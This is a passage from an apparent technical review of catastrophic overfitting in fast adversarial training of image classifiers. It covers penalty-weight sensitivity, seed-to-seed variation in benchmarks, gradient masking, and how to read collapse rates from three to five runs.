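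The three weights have only two degrees of freedom. Doubling $\lambda_1$ and halving the other two leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the products $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_1\lambda_3$ matter. Sweeping $\lambda_1$ alone changes the penalty's overall strength, while sweeping $\lambda_2$ or $\lambda_3$ also changes the balance between its terms. Three separate sensitivity plots would make the method appear to have three independent settings.

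The first part also simplifies, because $A$ is a sum over the abnormal images divided by $n$. Multiplying it by $n/m$ cancels $n$ and leaves the average loss reduction over the whole batch, with normal images counted as zero. The penalty is therefore zero when no image is abnormal and grows as more images become abnormal, which gives AAER some of the adaptivity that ELLE-A gets from its trigger. AAER adds almost no computation, because training already produces all the outputs it needs.

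Lin and colleagues report that AAER prevents collapse across radii, datasets and networks. But in the FastAT benchmark, a variant called N-AAER scored only 8.74 ± 11.65% on Tiny-ImageNet, the benchmark's hardest dataset.

### One weight for several datasets

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, make the best case for a weight that needs no retuning. They noticed that during a collapse, the activations (the outputs of an inner layer) for attacked images become very different from those for unattacked ones, and that a few channels account for most of the difference. They penalise the squared difference in activations between an attacked image and a randomly perturbed one, at a chosen position in the network. This difference is close to zero when training has not collapsed, so they expected a large weight to do little harm.

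They tried four weights at each of five positions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training at 12/255:

| Position | Weight 100 | Weight 200 | Weight 400 | Weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collapsed | Collapsed | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| B | Collapsed | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| C | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| D | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
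| E | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Did not learn |

At position B, the weight can vary fivefold with little effect, and Zhao and colleagues report that 200 also works on other datasets and networks. The narrow range of results on CIFAR-100 supports their claim: weights from 100 to 1,000 there all gave scores between 9.6% and 10.1% under AutoAttack at a test radius of 16/255.

But the position is also a setting, and four of the five positions failed at every weight. The table gives one result per combination of position and weight, with no measure of spread, so it can't show how reliable the three combinations that worked are.

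AutoAttack accuracy is a poor indicator of which runs in this table collapsed. At a weight of 400, the collapsed run at position E scored 19.94%, slightly above the 19.85% of the healthy run at position B, probably because the reported model predates the collapse.

### Nuclear-norm weights on three datasets

Pan gives the most detailed dose-response for a penalty. The loss in Pan's method has three terms:

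$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. In the other two, $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ stack these outputs for a batch of $B$ images. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm penalizes differences across the batch as a whole, while the squared term acts on each image separately. Both weights rise linearly during training, and the values below are their maxima.

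On CIFAR-10, Pan used $\gamma = 4$ and $m = 2.5$. CIFAR-100 needed other values:

| Nuclear-norm weight $\gamma$ | Squared-term weight $m$ | Runs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not listed | 3 | 24.93%, 25.82%, 26.36% |
| 0.5 | Not listed | 1 | 22.44% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 4 | 26.10 ± 0.39% |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4 | 26.57 ± 0.14% |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 4 | 27.15 ± 0.04% |
| 1.5 | Not listed | 1 | 27.12% |
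| 2.0 | Not listed | 1 | 25.45% |
| 4.0 | Not listed | 1 | 11.20% |

The weight $\gamma = 4$ gave the best fast method on CIFAR-10, but training with it failed on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 7.80% in a single run, while $\gamma = 1$ averaged 20.47 ± 0.11%. Pan describes the failed runs as collapsed but shows no training curves for them, so the failure may not be catastrophic overfitting in the strict sense.

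Pan calls the response on CIFAR-100 an inverted U. The right-hand side is convincing, since a drop from 27% to 11% is far too large for ordinary variation between healthy runs. The left-hand side is unconvincing because it depends on the single run at 0.5, which scored lower than all three runs without any nuclear-norm term. Either the seed was unlucky or the other weight was different. Without that point, accuracy rises gently from about 25.7% to 27.15%. Some of that rise comes from the squared term, since raising $m$ from 2.5 to 4.5 with $\gamma$ fixed at 1.0 added about half a point.

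LIET, the strongest published fast method on CIFAR-100 in the FastAT benchmark, scores 26.64 ± 0.13%. Pan's method matches it with $\gamma$ at 1.0 and $m$ at 4.5, and leads by 0.5 points with $\gamma$ at 1.25. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on a change of 0.25 in one weight. Pan found the weights by small sweeps and says that they do not transfer between datasets.

### A threshold for resets

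Pan's method collapsed on half its CIFAR-10 seeds, so Pan added a guard. After every epoch, the guard compares the network's PGD-10 accuracy on validation images with the best value so far. If accuracy has dropped by more than a threshold, training resumes from the averaged weights (the EMA). Two other settings require at least three epochs between resets and allow at most five resets per run.

| Threshold | Runs | AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
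|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 | 49.90% to 50.54%, with ten unnecessary resets |
| 5 points | 4 | 50.43% to 50.72% |
| 8 points | 4 | 50.19% to 50.61% |
| 10 points | 1 | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 2 | 50.40% and 7.84% |

The run with a threshold of 10 points used the same seed as one of the runs with a threshold of 8, and the two were identical through epoch 18. At epoch 19, accuracy dropped enough to trigger a reset at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. The run with the lower threshold recovered and finished at 50.61%. The other reset one epoch later, after the damage had also reached the averaged weights, and finished at 7.94%.

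Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because healthy runs never dropped more than 6.5 points below their best over 600 epochs, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. The drop that the 10-point threshold missed must therefore have been between 9.6 and 10 points. A threshold that is too low is safer than one that is too high, since unnecessary resets do little harm. The upper limit is less certain because it is the smallest initial drop among a modest number of collapses, and the next collapse could begin with a smaller one. The guard never acted in the main CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so they don't show whether 8 points suits datasets where robust accuracy is much lower.

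Pan also tried a gentler remedy that continuously pulls the weights towards their average. At a strength of 0.02, four of five runs finished above 50% and the fifth finished at 7.14%. At 0.05, the pull itself made training fail (8.15%).

### TRADES and inflated PGD accuracy

Multi-step training has a weight problem of its own. TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

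The KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the attacker alters the image, and $\beta$ is the regularisation weight. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks this way with ten-step attacks at 8/255. Some seeds gave networks that only looked robust, even though the settings were identical. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while a run that only looked robust scored 28.72% and 10.42%.

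Most of the damage came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. An attack without gradients should not beat one that has them, so this is a sign of gradient masking. The researchers call a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeds its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate of 0.1, they trained ten networks for each combination of $\beta$ and batch size:

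| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With $\beta$ at 3, quadrupling the batch size reduced the number of failed runs from ten out of ten to zero. With $\beta$ at 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 likewise reduced the number of unstable runs from ten out of ten to zero.

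The dataset matters at least as much. These runs used batches of 256:

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 unstable | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

A $\beta$ of 1 or 3 can seem fine when tuned on CIFAR-10 but produce mostly masked models on CIFAR-100. Tuning on CIFAR-100 with PGD-10 might not reveal the problem either. When Li and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, networks trained on CIFAR-100 with $\beta$ at 1, 3 and 6 scored 28.8%, 28.5% and 29.4% under PGD-10, but 4.8%, 22.9% and 24.4% under AutoAttack.

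Their remedy relies on a measure called FOSC, which estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss from the point where it stopped. A high value means the attack did not converge. In the unstable run they analysed most closely, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while PGD-10 accuracy barely moved. Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update, and the remedy imitates this. If FOSC on the validation images exceeds a threshold after an epoch, the remedy adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. Checkpoint selection also skips any model whose FOSC is above the threshold.

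On seeds that had been unstable, the remedy raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92 ± 3.44% to 19.99 ± 0.29%, about the level of the ordinary runs (20.09%). It adds three settings: the threshold, the amount of noise and the number of noisy batches.

### Whether one setting carries over

A remedy makes training less sensitive if its own setting has a wider safe range than the setting it protects. GradAlign is an improvement by this standard. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its weight can vary by a factor of 16, whereas raising the FGSM-RS step size by a fifth, from 10/255 to 12/255, destroyed all robustness. The nuclear-norm penalty does much worse, since roughly tripling its best weight on CIFAR-100 led to a 16-point drop.

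The safe range of weights also has to stay in about the same place across datasets. GradAlign's best weight differs by a factor of 12.5 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN at the same radius, and the best nuclear-norm weight on CIFAR-10 fails on both harder datasets. On a new dataset, these remedies therefore move the sensitivity from the attack step to the weight. GradAlign might avoid this if a single high weight, such as 2, prevented collapse everywhere with only a small loss of accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results suggest this, but they report no run with that weight at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The evidence of reduced sensitivity is stronger for the activation penalty, with its weight of 200, and for SORA, which uses fixed settings across six datasets. However, neither paper reports the repeated runs needed to reveal an occasional collapse.

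Retuning also uses up the time that fast training is meant to save. Pan lists 25 CIFAR-100 runs with different penalty weights, and 21 of them used weights that the final method did not keep. At 1.05 hours per run, those 21 took about 22 hours. PGD training takes about two hours, so each later run saves a little under an hour, and it takes 23 more runs on the same dataset to recover the time spent on tuning.

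## Repeated runs of the same configuration

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on luck by training repeatedly with the same settings and changing only the random seed. Because adversarial training is slow, most papers report only three or five runs. One of the few tables with ten runs uses a dataset of handwritten digits, on which each run takes very little compute.

### Ten seeds on MNIST

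In an appendix, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS with R+FGSM, an older single-step attack with a random start that Tramèr and colleagues had proposed in 2017. Both attacks had a radius of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. R+FGSM first moves every pixel up or down by exactly 0.15 and then takes a step of 0.15. FGSM-RS draws the starting change uniformly from the whole allowed region, and here it took a step of 0.3. The researchers trained all four combinations of start and step with ten seeds each, and measured robust accuracy:

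| Random start | Step 0.15 | Step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by exactly 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 72.92 ± 10.40% | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start makes a larger difference than the longer step. Lengthening the step raises the mean by 13 points with a uniform start and lowers it by eight without one, though the eight-point drop is small compared with standard deviations above 30.

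Wong and colleagues do not list the forty individual scores, but the averages still limit what those scores can have been. In a set of $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, no single run $x_i$ can lie further from the mean than

$$|x_i - \bar x| \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\, s$$

In a set of ten runs, no run can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. Every run with both changes therefore scored at least 84%. The uniform start with the short step gave erratic results, but every run scored at least 43%, so none failed completely.

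The fixed start gave much less consistent results, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. If four runs had reached 86% and six had scored zero, the mean would be 34.4% and the standard deviation 44 points. The actual spread is smaller, so either a few runs ended in between or the failed runs kept a little accuracy. Without training curves for these runs, it is unclear whether the low scores came from an abrupt collapse. The table shows that two versions of "FGSM with a random start" can differ greatly in reliability, and a single lucky run of the older version could have looked about as good as the newer one.

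### Twenty-one methods with three seeds each

The FastAT benchmark uses fewer seeds but covers far more methods. Pan and Yao rewrote 21 methods in a single codebase and ran each with seeds 0, 1 and 2 on three datasets. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images, the same optimiser, the same random crops and flips, and no extra training data.

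According to the reported timings, training all 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours of GPU time, so the three seeds took 52 hours. Ten seeds would have taken about a week. On Tiny-ImageNet, a single seed takes about 80 hours, which helps explain why three seeds is the usual number.

These are some of the results under AutoAttack. NuAT is the published method whose nuclear-norm penalty Pan later adopted, and ZeroGrad modifies a single-step attack without adding computation.

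| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19% | 25.00 ± 0.14% | 18.15 ± 1.11% |
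| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |

On CIFAR-10, 16 of the 21 methods have a standard deviation across seeds below 0.7 points, so the seed has little effect on most methods. For a few, the seed affects results more than the choice of method does.

Pan and Yao write that stability tends to get worse on harder datasets. The table supports this for NuAT between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. But ELLE's spread falls from 25 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.21 on Tiny-ImageNet. The spread exceeds 0.7 points for five methods on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and only two in their Tiny-ImageNet table, though accuracies are also lower there, which leaves less room for variation. They describe NuAT's instability as growing further on Tiny-ImageNet,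 but its spread under AutoAttack fell to 0.44 points. NuAT does badly there with every seed, so its results are consistently poor rather than unstable.

### Working back to the individual runs

The paper reports means and standard deviations but no scores for individual seeds. With only three runs, the mean and standard deviation nearly determine the scores. For example, ELLE's result on CIFAR-10 is 32.46 ± 25.27%. Unless one of its runs beat every method in the table, one run must have scored between 3% and 4% and the other two must have averaged about 47%.

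If the two good runs scored the same, the same arithmetic works for the other attacks. CR is a second set of strong attacks from the same research group.

| Attack | Reported result | Each good run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77% | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.1% | 3.3% |

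The last two columns are estimates, but the pattern matches gradient masking. The failed network looks only six points worse than the others under PGD-10 but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. How sensitive a method seems to its seed therefore depends on the attack used to test it. Researchers who tested only with PGD-10 would have reported a spread of 3.5 points for ELLE and probably not considered it important.

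FGSM-RS has a milder version of the problem. With three runs, no score can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean, so none of its CIFAR-10 runs scored below 36.9%. Most likely, two runs scored near 46% and one near 37%. Plain FGSM averages 37.28%, and Pan saw it collapse with all three seeds under the same protocol, so the low FGSM-RS run probably collapsed too. A run that collapses early is still scored on an averaged model that kept its robustness, and such a model seems to score about 37%.

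A small spread across runs does not show that a method works. Plain FGSM has one of the steadier results on CIFAR-10, at ± 0.30 points, presumably because it fails in the same way every time.

In the benchmark's released training curves, Pan found 11 collapses among 63 runs on CIFAR-10 and nine that could be identified on CIFAR-100. Pan does not break these counts down by method, though plain FGSM probably accounts for three of the 11. Weight averaging hid many of the collapses on CIFAR-10 but gave less protection on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. In seven of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights never collapsed during training, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the original weights. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs, after a delay of 1 to 29 epochs.

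N-AAER's Tiny-ImageNet result probably comes from two seeds rather than three, one good and one collapsed. The method has no row in Pan and Yao's Tiny-ImageNet table, but Pan lists it at 8.74 ± 11.65%, taken from the released results. For three runs to give these figures, one would have to score about 22%, above every method in the comparison. Two runs at 17.0% and 0.5% would give the same mean and standard deviation.

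### Arguments for and against shared settings

Comparing methods under shared settings removes obvious sources of unfairness, such as using weight averaging for only one of two methods, or training them with different schedule lengths, data augmentation or ways of choosing a checkpoint. A common codebase also prevents small implementation differences from being mistaken for differences between methods.

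However, a method's inventors tuned it for their own settings, and the benchmark may put it outside the range where it works. The clearest example is FGSM-RS, which Wong and colleagues recommended with a cyclic schedule of 15 to 30 epochs, while the benchmark trains it for 100. Its uneven results are good evidence about FGSM-RS over 100 epochs but weak evidence about the original recipe.

NuAT's poor result on CIFAR-100 may have a similar cause. Pan's method, which uses NuAT's penalty, worked on CIFAR-100 only with a much smaller weight than on CIFAR-10. Each method in the benchmark has its own configuration file in addition to the shared one, but Pan and Yao don't describe searching for good method-specific values under the new protocol. If they used the same NuAT weight for all three datasets, the 14.41% result shows how badly that weight transfers to CIFAR-100, and NuAT might do far better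 if retuned.

Label smoothing could also have contributed to ELLE's failed run. ELLE penalises the squared error of a linear fit to the loss, and smoothing the labels changes the shape and range of that loss, so a penalty weight chosen without smoothing may be too weak or too strong with it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the run may have failed by chance.

Weight averaging helps unreliable methods more than reliable ones, so using it for both makes them look more alike than they are. A healthy run gains a few points from it, but a collapsed run can get nearly its whole score from it, as when plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method in their table gets both, except one version of PGD training that lacks weight averaging. That argument fails at least for weight averaging, because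 the benefit differs so much between runs.

Giving every method the same tuning budget on every dataset would address most of these objections, but it would multiply the compute required. Trying just five values of one setting with a single seed on CIFAR-10 would take 87 hours for the 21 methods, more than the runs for all three seeds combined.

The settings may also suit some methods better than others because the benchmark's first author, Chao Pan, co-authored four of the methods in it: LIET and three that start the attack from a universal perturbation, meaning one that works on many images. All four are among the six best fast methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 0.22 points or less. They may simply be good methods, but a research group naturally develops its methods under settings close to the ones it later standardises, so an outside group should repeat the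 comparison under a different protocol.

### Four seeds with and without a guard

Pan's paper on weight drift, which has no other author, lists results seed by seed. That makes it possible to check a claim that the averages alone would seem to support. The method is the one with the nuclear-norm penalty, and the guard is the rule that resets the weights to their running average after a large drop in validation accuracy. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10:

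| Seed | Without the guard | With the guard | Resets by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Healthy | 50.19% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.57% | 50.40% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.48% | 50.61% | 4 |
| 3 | Healthy | 50.60% | 0 |

Pan reports only the average, 50.67%, for the two healthy runs without the guard. The guard appears to have turned two failures into successes, and Pan writes that it "removes the coin flip entirely". The paper's text mentions three resets for seed 2, but its table lists four.

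But the guard triggered a reset in only one of the four runs. With seed 1, training collapsed without the guard but not with it, even though the guard never reset anything in that run. Until its first reset, the guard only reads a validation accuracy that the protocol computes anyway, so it cannot have prevented the collapse. Something else must have differed between the two runs with seed 1.

The failed run with seed 1 still looked robust on the validation images at the end of training. The guard monitors robust accuracy on those images, so it would not have detected the failure even if it had been switched on. Pan attributes the result to the network having memorised the validation data. That is hard to accept as it stands, because a network cannot memorise images it never trains on. Some validation images may have leaked into training, or the check may have used a different split of the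 data.

The guard was idle with healthy seeds 0 and 3. With seed 3, the networks trained with and without it had identical accuracy on clean images (79.28%) and under PGD-50 (54.98%), as expected if an idle guard changes nothing. With seed 0, however, clean accuracy was 79.84% without the guard and 79.46% with it, and accuracy under PGD-50 was 54.94% without it and 54.60% with it. These differences are small, but they should not exist if the guard was the only thing that changed.

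The evidence is better for seed 2, the remaining seed. Besides the runs with different thresholds, which were identical until the guard triggered, Pan reset the weights at epoch 18 of that seed without any detection, and that run finished at 49.99%. In another control, the guard's signal led to a change of loss instead of a reset, and the run ended at 7.05%. So the reset itself can rescue a run when it comes early enough.

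One control run collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its allowance of five resets and finished at 7.54%. Pan states in the abstract that the method removes catastrophic overfitting "in every one of our runs", which is true of the headline runs but not of this one.

The guarded runs also help estimate how often the method collapses without a guard, because a run in which the guard never acts is another run of the unguarded method. Two of the four original runs collapsed. Adding the guarded runs with seeds 0 and 1, both healthy, makes it two out of six. The guarded run with seed 2 began to collapse before the guard acted, and counting it as a separate collapse makes it three out of seven. Seed 3 adds nothing, since its two runs appear to be the same. The collapse rate could easily be a third rather than the half seen in the original four runs.

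### Healthy runs differ too

Pan's CIFAR-100 results show what ordinary variation looks like when no run fails. All three rows below come from the same method, with slightly different penalty weights and four seeds each:

| Nuclear-norm weight | Squared-term weight | AutoAttack accuracy of the four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 25.53%, 26.41%, 26.23%, 26.24% |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 26.61%, 26.35%, 26.66%, 26.64% |
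| 1.25 | 4.5 | 27.20%, 27.13%, 27.13%, 27.13% |

The standard deviations are 0.39, 0.14 and 0.04 points. A small change in a weight is unlikely to make training ten times more repeatable, so most of this difference probably comes from estimating the standard deviations from so few runs. In the last row, three networks trained with different seeds each classified exactly 2,713 of the 10,000 test images correctly. That can happen by chance, but not often when scores usually vary by a dozen images or more, so it is the first result to check when rerunning the code.

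The runs in the first row all trained successfully, but their results span nearly a full point, which is more than the gap between many published methods.

### Why a seed has no fixed outcome

The table above shows why it would be a mistake to call seed 1 a bad seed for Pan's method. The program determines how each of the seed's random numbers is used, so changing the program can change the outcome for the same seed.

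A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random start for a batch of 128 images uses 393,216 random numbers. Suppose a researcher adds a PGD test with random starts on 1,000 validation images, using the generator used for training. The test uses about three million random numbers, so from then on the training images come in a different order, with different crops and different starting points for the attack, even though the seed and every setting are unchanged.

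This usually makes little difference, as with seed 0. When training is close to collapse, however, the feedback between a weakening attack and a network that exploits its weakness can magnify a small difference into the gap between 50% and 7%. Pan lists the effect of added measurements as a limitation of the paper but does not use it to explain the two outcomes of seed 1. Some such change between the two versions of the program is still the most natural explanation.

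Which seeds collapse depends on the exact version of the program, so another group should expect to reproduce the configuration's collapse rate but not necessarily the same failing seeds. For example, if two laboratories each run seeds 0 to 3, and seeds 1 and 2 collapse in the first but seeds 0 and 3 collapse in the second, the second laboratory has confirmed the original result.

### Evidence from other groups

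The benchmark and the guard paper share an author and a codebase. They also share a set of baseline results, because Pan retrained none of the published methods for the comparison. The two therefore should not count as independent confirmation of any result. No outside group seems to have published a rerun of either.

There is independent evidence on the older methods. Judging by the reported averages, FGSM-RS at the usual radius, with a step of 10/255 and about 30 epochs, worked in all three of Wong and colleagues' runs and all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's. But *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that catastrophic overfitting "still happens on occasion" at the recommended setting, a phrase that doesn't specify a rate. These reports are compatible, because a method that collapses in one run out of ten on average has a more than 40% chance of completing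 eight runs without a failure.

The same paper offers an explanation for why the outcome might depend on chance. It argues that FGSM-RS training starts to overfit from time to time but usually recovers, because a random starting point can still lead the attack in a useful direction. Recovery is likely but not certain, and it becomes less likely late in training, when the learning rate is small. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. This also kept training on course, which they took as confirmation that the ability to recover matters more than the random start itself. If they are right, every run repeatedly starts to overfit and collapses the first time it fails to recover, so two seeds could end very differently without any difference that could have been measured beforehand.

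In their 2026 work on backdoors, Zhao and colleagues report results more usefully, giving the number of stable runs out of three alongside the accuracies. They also report that an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights did not keep training stable, and the network lost its robustness in the later stages. Clipping the weights helped partly, but a run could still relapse at any point. With such a partial remedy, stability at epoch 30 gives little assurance about epoch 60, so a count of stable runs needs to be reported with the length of training.

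Abad Rocamora and colleagues' rerun of GradAlign at a radius of 16/255 is the closest thing to a replication, and it was much less stable than the original. The set-ups were not identical, so either the seeds or a small difference in settings could be responsible.

Independent studies with ten runs per configuration are even rarer. Duesterwald and colleagues ran each configuration in their grid ten times but reported only averages. Li and colleagues' counts of unstable TRADES runs included one in ten and seven in ten, which is direct evidence that some configurations fail on some seeds and not on others. Nobody has published a comparable ten-seed count for the single-step methods in the benchmark.

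## What a mean over three to five seeds can establish

Ten-seed counts are missing for most methods, so readers must rely on means over three to five runs. Such a mean combines how often a method collapses with how accurate it is when it doesn't. Three to five seeds give a fair estimate of that accuracy but very little information about the collapse rate, so it is better to estimate the two separately.

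### A model with two outcomes

Suppose that a run collapses with probability $p$ and is otherwise healthy. Healthy runs have an average accuracy of $h$ with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and collapsed runs have an average of $c$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Over many runs, the mean accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,h + p\,c$$

Healthy runs lie $p(h-c)$ above this mean on average, and collapsed runs lie $(1-p)(h-c)$ below it. Squaring the two distances and weighting each by its probability gives $p(1-p)(h-c)^2$. Adding the scatter within each group gives the variance of a single run:

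$$(1-p)\,\sigma_h^2 + p\,\sigma_c^2 + p(1-p)(h-c)^2$$

The last term dominates unless collapses are extremely rare. Pan's four unguarded CIFAR-10 runs, two near 51% under AutoAttack and two near 7.5%, average 29.1%, and no run came within 21 points of that mean. With $p = 1/2$ and a gap of 43.1 points, the last term is 465. Healthy runs of this method scatter by about 0.2 points, which contributes 0.02. At a collapse rate of 1%, the last term would still be 18. It would be as small as the variance among healthy runs only if about one run in 47,000 collapsed.

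Adding "± one standard deviation" to the mean doesn't reveal the failures either. If we ignore the scatter among collapsed runs and among successful ones, collapsed runs lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations below the mean, where $p$ is the collapse rate. That is more than one standard deviation whenever $p$ is under a half, so the printed range leaves out every collapsed run. At a collapse rate of 20%, the distance is two standard deviations.

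This also happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, about 30% of an algorithm's runs failed. The range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs, which, by the formula, are 1.5 standard deviations below it. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. That also takes many runs, because with three seeds there is only a 14% chance that any run falls below the true 5th percentile.

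ELLE's 32.46 ± 25.27% on CIFAR-10 fits the same model, with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. These values assume that the two healthy runs scored the same, which puts them $s/\sqrt{3}$ above the mean and the failed run $2s/\sqrt{3}$ below it, where $s$ is the standard deviation. The assumption is approximate, but healthy runs of most methods fall within one percentage point of each other.

Which of the two properties matters more depends on how the method will be used. A user who can test the finished network properly can retrain until a run succeeds, which takes $1/(1-p)$ runs on average at a collapse rate of $p$. Pan's unguarded method takes 1.05 hours per run, so at a collapse rate of one half it would take 2.1 hours on average. Ordinary PGD training takes about two hours and reaches nearly the same accuracy, so the unguarded method would save no time. At a collapse rate of 10%, it would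 save more than 40% of the time.

### How high the collapse rate could be

The chance that $n$ runs all stay healthy is $(1-p)^n$. A common convention is to rule out any collapse rate that would have made this chance less than 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives an upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, none collapsed | Upper bound on the collapse rate | Chance of missing a 20% rate | Chance of missing a 5% rate |
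|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% | 86% |
| 4 | 53% | 41% | 81% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | Below 0.01% | 5% |

Three runs can all succeed even if the method fails more often than it works. A failure rate of 20% is plausible, since 11 of the benchmark's 63 CIFAR-10 runs (17%) collapsed.

Pan reports the 53% bound for the four guarded runs as a limitation. Pan's main evidence that these runs are stable is that validation accuracy in healthy runs never came near the guard's threshold. Tracking how close each run comes to failure is sensible, since it gives more information from a few runs than counting failures alone. But this observation comes from 600 epochs, equivalent to only six full runs, and one of Pan's failures never showed up on the validation images.

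If only some of a few runs collapse, the collapse rate is almost as uncertain. The standard exact 95% interval is 1% to 91% for one collapse in three runs and 7% to 93% for two in four. The range is a little narrower if every run collapses, since the rate is then probably at least 37% with three runs and at least 55% with five. So the three collapses of plain FGSM show that it fails often, but not that it always fails.

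Comparing two collapse rates is harder still. Pan's unguarded method collapsed in two of four runs and the guarded version in none. Fisher's exact test asks how often such a split would arise if the guard made no difference. There are 28 ways to pick which two of the eight runs collapse, and in six of them both collapses fall in the unguarded group. That is a chance of 21%, or 43% if we also count the opposite split. (The test assumes eight independent runs, and there are at most seven, because seed 3 seems to have produced the same run twice.)

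With ten runs of each, the same proportions (half the unguarded runs collapsing and none of the guarded ones) would bring the p-value down to 0.03. With three runs of each, the p-value would be 0.10 even if one method collapsed every time and the other never did. Counting collapses in a three-seed benchmark therefore can't establish, at the usual threshold of 0.05, that one method collapses less often than another.

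The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the available runs with replacement, doesn't solve this. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested it by training five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 video games. The bootstrap's 95% intervals were reliable from about ten runs but too narrow with three. The problem is worse for collapses, because if all three runs are healthy, no resample can include a collapse, and the bootstrap estimates a collapse rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

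Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the scores before averaging. If a method collapses in a quarter of its runs, the interquartile mean would exclude every collapse and average only runs that trained successfully. They meant it for scores pooled over many games, and they recommend showing the whole distribution when scores form several clusters.

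### How accurate the healthy runs are

Small samples do much better on healthy runs, because these scatter so little. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their mean is a fixed multiple of the measured standard deviation:

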